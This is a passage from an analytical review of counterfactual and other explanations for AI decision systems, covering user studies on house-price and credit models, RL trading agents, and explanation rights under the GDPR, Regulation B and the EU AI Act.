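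After the mistake, the certainty figure and the longer list of data limited the fall in use of the advice by similar amounts. The results therefore favour a statement of reliability at the start, but they don't show that it works better than an explanation after a loss. The game had very small stakes, and only 85 people saw the certainty figure. We also don't know whether people would have believed an inflated figure just as readily, which would have raised their use of bad advice too.

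A track record is harder to invent than an explanation, but in investing it is often too short to be informative. A backtest, which runs the agent on past prices, can cover decades, but a developer may have tried many versions on the same prices and kept the one that did best. That version's past results will then look better than its future ones.

A single reliability figure also doesn't help people choose which recommendations to reject. Suppose an adviser is right 70 per cent of the time in half of its cases and 50 per cent in the other half, while the investor on her own is right 55 per cent of the time in both. If she knows only the adviser's overall figure of 60 per cent, she does best by always following the advice. If each recommendation comes with its own figure, she can follow the adviser in the first half and her own judgement in the second, and be right 62.5 per cent of the time.

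That gain depends on accurate estimates of how likely the advice is to be right, which an RL agent doesn't normally produce. The keep-or-sell agent's gap of −1 is a difference in expected reward, not a probability. A developer would have to convert such gaps into probabilities and check them against later results, which takes a lot of data for the same reason a track record does.

Counterfactuals could help most when the trader has information that the agent lacks. Suppose the agent recommends selling a share at a volatility of 30 per cent, but the trader knows that a faulty price feed has inflated this figure and that the real one is about 22. If the explanation is that the agent would have recommended keeping the share at any volatility below 25 per cent, she can see that the fault changed the recommendation, so she should reject it. If the threshold had been 20, she would know that the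 agent would have recommended selling anyway. She couldn't learn this from the agent's track record, or from a confidence figure calculated from the same faulty data.

Researchers could test this by planting errors in some of the agent's inputs and telling traders about them. Only some of the errors would change the agent's recommendation. One group of traders would see counterfactuals, another would see confidence figures and a third would see only the recommendations. If counterfactuals help people decide when to follow the agent, the first group should reject more of the recommendations that the errors changed than the other groups do, without rejecting more of the unchanged ones.

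## Do counterfactuals help people judge credit and valuation models?

In one experiment, counterfactual explanations helped people estimate house prices slightly better, but only when the explanations gave ranges instead of single values. In a much larger experiment on credit decisions, explanations of how the lender's algorithm worked made people worse at spotting wrong refusals, but that experiment did not test counterfactuals. The credit and valuation models in these studies make a single prediction, such as a price or a risk of missed payments, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent makes a series of decisions.

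People probably read explanations of RL decisions much as they read explanations of credit and valuation models. Someone who mistakes a clear rule for a sound one when judging a loan could make the same mistake about a trading agent's sale. The measured effects carry over less well, because researchers can compare an estimate with a house's known value, while one month's return is weak evidence of whether a trade was wise.

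An RL agent can also affect its own later inputs. Suppose an agent sets a customer's credit limit at £500 and she spends £400 a month, or 80 per cent of the limit. If the agent then refuses to raise her limit, a correct counterfactual might be that it would have agreed if she had used 40 per cent. She could easily conclude that she spends too much, although the agent's earlier decision produced the high figure. With a limit of £1,000, the same spending would have been 40 per cent. The one-step studies don't test whether people notice the effect of the agent's earlier decision.

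### Estimating house prices

The house-price experiment comes from *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. Its 236 participants were online workers who used a model that predicts prices from ten features, such as living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. The data were synthetic but based on the Dutch housing market. Each person saw the predictions either alone or with feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

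Both kinds of counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less. A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, such as a living area of 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres, and the lower valuation holds anywhere in that range. In the experiment, each range covered about 10 per cent of the feature's full spread.

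Everyone went through the same three stages:

1. For 20 houses, people saw the features, the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. They learned the true price afterwards.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw both answers and any explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they saw the features and chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. They received no feedback.

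In the first stage, interval counterfactuals reduced people's errors by 0.16 standard deviations compared with no explanation, point counterfactuals by 0.12, and feature importance scores by 0.10. Only the interval result was statistically significant. The paper claims that its results "firmly establish the superiority of interval-based explanations", although it found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation. The gap between intervals and points is only 0.04, and chance could easily produce a gap that small, since the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each comparison with the control group.

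In the second stage, no group was significantly better than the control group at estimating either the true price or the AI's prediction. The explanations may have helped people adjust a prediction they could see, but didn't teach them how the model values houses. In several of the RL studies, people became better at predicting an agent, but those agents chose among a handful of actions, which is probably easier to learn than a price that depends on ten features.

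In the third stage, people who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations, with estimated odds about 54 times higher. A figure that large probably means that many people chose the same option almost every time. The other two groups did not choose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, every group chose the AI for most houses, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference.

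In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also found that women made smaller errors than men and relied on the AI more. Education, age and experience with AI did not account for the difference.

### Were people right to rely on the model more?

Relying more on this model was probably a good idea on average, because people tended to make larger errors on their own than when they used its estimates. The model was decent but not outstanding. It accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in prices, so its typical error was about half the standard deviation of prices. People didn't know how accurate it was and had to judge it from the feedback in the first two stages.

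The comparison of errors is not entirely fair, because people chose which houses to value themselves, and those may have been harder to value. In a better test, people would estimate the value of every house before being offered the AI's estimate. Researchers could then count how often they chose the more accurate of the two.

Even if the extra reliance reduced errors, the explanations may not have made anyone's trust more accurate. People saw no prediction or explanation before choosing in the third stage, so the explanations could only have changed their general opinion of the AI, not helped them spot a particular bad estimate.

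The researchers acknowledge that they would have needed to vary the model's accuracy to tell whether the reliance was warranted. The mushroom experiment did vary accuracy, and its point counterfactuals did not significantly change how often people followed either system.

Ranges may still be worth testing on an RL agent, because a range contains more information than a point. A trader who learns only that the keep-or-sell agent would have kept its share at a volatility of 24 per cent can't tell whether it would also have kept it at 20. The trader could tell if the explanation gave a range, such as any volatility from 10 to 24 per cent.

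### Spotting a wrong refusal

The best evidence on credit comes from *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine being each of five credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Participants earned money for correct answers and knew the algorithm could make mistakes.

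The algorithm correctly approved one applicant and correctly refused another. The other three refusals were wrong. In one, the algorithm used a record of debt collection that did not match the applicant's profile. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection and left out an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit. In the last, it left out an income of £280,000.

The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, its sources, and how the applicant compared with past applicants. A second group saw only the features the algorithm considered, with the importance and direction of each feature's effect. A third group saw both kinds of explanation combined, and a fourth saw these plus the exact decision rule. The table shows the control group's results and how much each other group differed from them, in percentage points.

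| | List of data | Features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval accepted | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal accepted | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal from wrong data challenged | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal from one feature challenged | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income challenged | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
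| Confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The explanations of the algorithm's logic made people more confident but less accurate. About 84 per cent of people who saw them could identify the most important feature, compared with 67 per cent of the control group, but this better understanding of the algorithm evidently didn't help them judge whether its decisions were right.

The overall scores depend on the unusual mix of cases, so the table's separate rows are more informative. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading anything would have been right 80 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three groups that saw the algorithm's logic. With a more accurate lender, the harm would be smaller because there would be fewer wrong refusals to miss, but the table shows almost no benefit in the correct cases to offset it.

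Belton and colleagues also used their own predictions of missed payments, not what real borrowers did, to decide which refusals were wrong. A high income doesn't guarantee repayment, so some people who accepted the last two refusals may have had sensible reasons.

Adding the decision rule to the combination reduced successful challenges by 12 percentage points when the algorithm relied on one feature and by 5 points when it ignored income. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

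A counterfactual could have the same effect, because it often covers only a small part of the decision rule. If an applicant learns that she would have received credit without a record of debt collection, she may check that the record exists and look no further. An "even if" explanation might prompt a better question. The applicant whose income the algorithm ignored could be told that it would have refused her even if she had earned £1 million. That would make the flaw obvious, but she might instead receive a less revealing explanation about debt.

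### Ratings and preferences

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports much more favourable results from a simulated loan game. People worked with two AIs, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with feature importance, 3.87 with contextual explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones, which let people ask questions.

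Only 15 people took part, and each saw one of four kinds of explanation, so the groups averaged fewer than four people. If the highest- and lowest-scoring groups had four members each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them would run from about 0.1 to 2.4 points. One unusually trusting person could account for much of the result. The paper reports that 15 people were enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but a standard calculation for comparing four groups gives a required sample of about 180, even with a less strict significance threshold than the paper's.

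The study's design is also unclear. Sunny reports five loan scenarios in one place and 15 for each AI in another. The paper also calls the interactive explanations "query-based" in the methods but "counterfactual" in the discussion. The game recorded people's loan decisions, but the paper reports only their ratings.

The main problem is that the published averages combine trust in the accurate and inaccurate AIs, so we can't tell from them whether interactive explanations raised trust only in the accurate one. A larger sample would not fix this. Sunny writes that people were more accepting of the inaccurate AI when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, and treats this as a sign that they value fairness, but it could equally be a sign of misplaced trust.

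Interviews for a related study, Sunny's *Trust in Transparency* (2025), give a better idea of why interaction might help. Seven people submitted imaginary loan applications and changed the details to see what happened. One found that the system approved an application with an income of 30,000 and rejected one with an income of 25,000. That person had in effect run a counterfactual test, and knew the result was true of the model because the model itself produced it.

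Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Effective Explainable AI*, asked people to rank designs for explaining financial AI, including counterfactuals. End-users preferred concise displays, such as a few decision rules or a chart of their risk beside similar cases, while compliance officers, consultants and developers often favoured more complete and technical ones. But in Belton and colleagues' experiment, a decision rule made people worse at challenging wrong refusals, so a lender that chose a format based on customers' preferences might choose a harmful one.

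### Advice to a refused applicant

A refused applicant may care more about getting credit next time than about judging the model. Unlike a feature importance score, a counterfactual can give her a target, such as the £45,000 income in the earlier loan example.

People can learn from counterfactual advice when the model's output is all that matters. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025), participants chose plants to feed an imaginary alien, and counterfactuals showed which choices would have improved its health. The analysis included 70 of the 101 participants, and 24 of those 70 were in a group without explanations. One of the two counterfactual methods improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust, and people relied on its suggestions significantly more than on the other method's.

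In the game, a model determines whether the alien's health improves, so a diet that meets the model's criteria is good by definition. A lender's model only estimates whether an applicant will repay, and she has to live with the loan afterwards. Advice that would get the model to approve her can therefore still be bad for her in several ways.

Her other details may change along with the one in the explanation. Suppose she finds a new job that pays £45,000. If the model also counts years with the same employer, that figure drops from six to zero and she may still not qualify. The original explanation was correct on the assumption that only her income would change. A causal model of how people raise their incomes could have revealed the problem in advance.

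The lender may also have retrained its model in the meantime. If the new version requires £48,000, she has spent two years reaching a target that no longer applies. The methods for robust counterfactuals described earlier are meant to allow for retraining, usually by recommending that the applicant make a larger change. If she had aimed for £50,000, she would have met the new requirement, but she might have needed another year to do so. A lender could instead promise to honour the original target for a fixed period and accept the extra risk itself.

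A more awkward case is a feature that predicts repayment without causing it. Suppose 4 per cent of borrowers with a savings account fail to repay, compared with 12 per cent of those without one, because careful people tend to open accounts. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted risk is below 10 per cent. An applicant without an account learns that she would have qualified with one, so she opens an account and puts almost nothing in it. The model now approves her, but her real risk is still 12 per cent, so she may end up with a debt she can't repay.

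The advice stops working if many people take it. Suppose 1,000 borrowers originally had savings accounts and another 4,000 people open one to qualify. About 40 of the first group and 480 of the second will fail to repay, which is 10.4 per cent of the 5,000. A new model that relies on savings accounts would then refuse all of them, including the careful borrowers who had accounts from the start.

Advice to pay off existing debt is safer, because lower repayments leave more money for a new loan. A lender should therefore check that the applicant can make a recommended change and that it would make her more likely to repay. The nearest counterfactual doesn't guarantee either. Both are harder to check when an RL agent sets credit limits, because following the advice can also change the agent's decisions in the months before she applies again.

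A counterfactual can also help her contest the refusal. If she learns that she would have qualified without a debt collection on her record, and she has never had a debt in collection, she has found an error in the data and doesn't need to change anything.

### What the law requires

European law gives applicants a right to an explanation partly so that they can contest decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that suggested the opposite.

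The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Court held that someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects has "a genuine right to an explanation". The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

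The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, which the judgment permits but does not require. The judgment also doesn't require the explanation to give the smallest change or one the applicant could make, so a firm could still choose a convenient one.

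The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A counterfactual that the firm has checked on the real model should meet this requirement more easily than a surrogate tree that often disagrees with the model. But Belton and colleagues' results suggest that a firm could describe its decision rule accurately and still leave people less able to recognise a wrong refusal, which would undermine the Court's reason for requiring an explanation.

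In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. "Income insufficient for the amount requested" is an acceptable reason. The lender doesn't have to add what income would have been sufficient, so the notice identifies a feature but need not contain a counterfactual.

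Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It doesn't mention counterfactuals. The right applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring, as the lending-software company ezbob notes. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, Article 86 is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it could cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score.

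Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended text. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but delayed the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The text doesn't explain how anyone could use the right in Article 86 before then.

The same amendment exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a private lender that introduced its model in 2026 and kept the same design would not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation, even in 2028. Refused applicants in the EU therefore depend mainly on the GDPR for now. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR too, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending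 the AI Act*, those changes were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.
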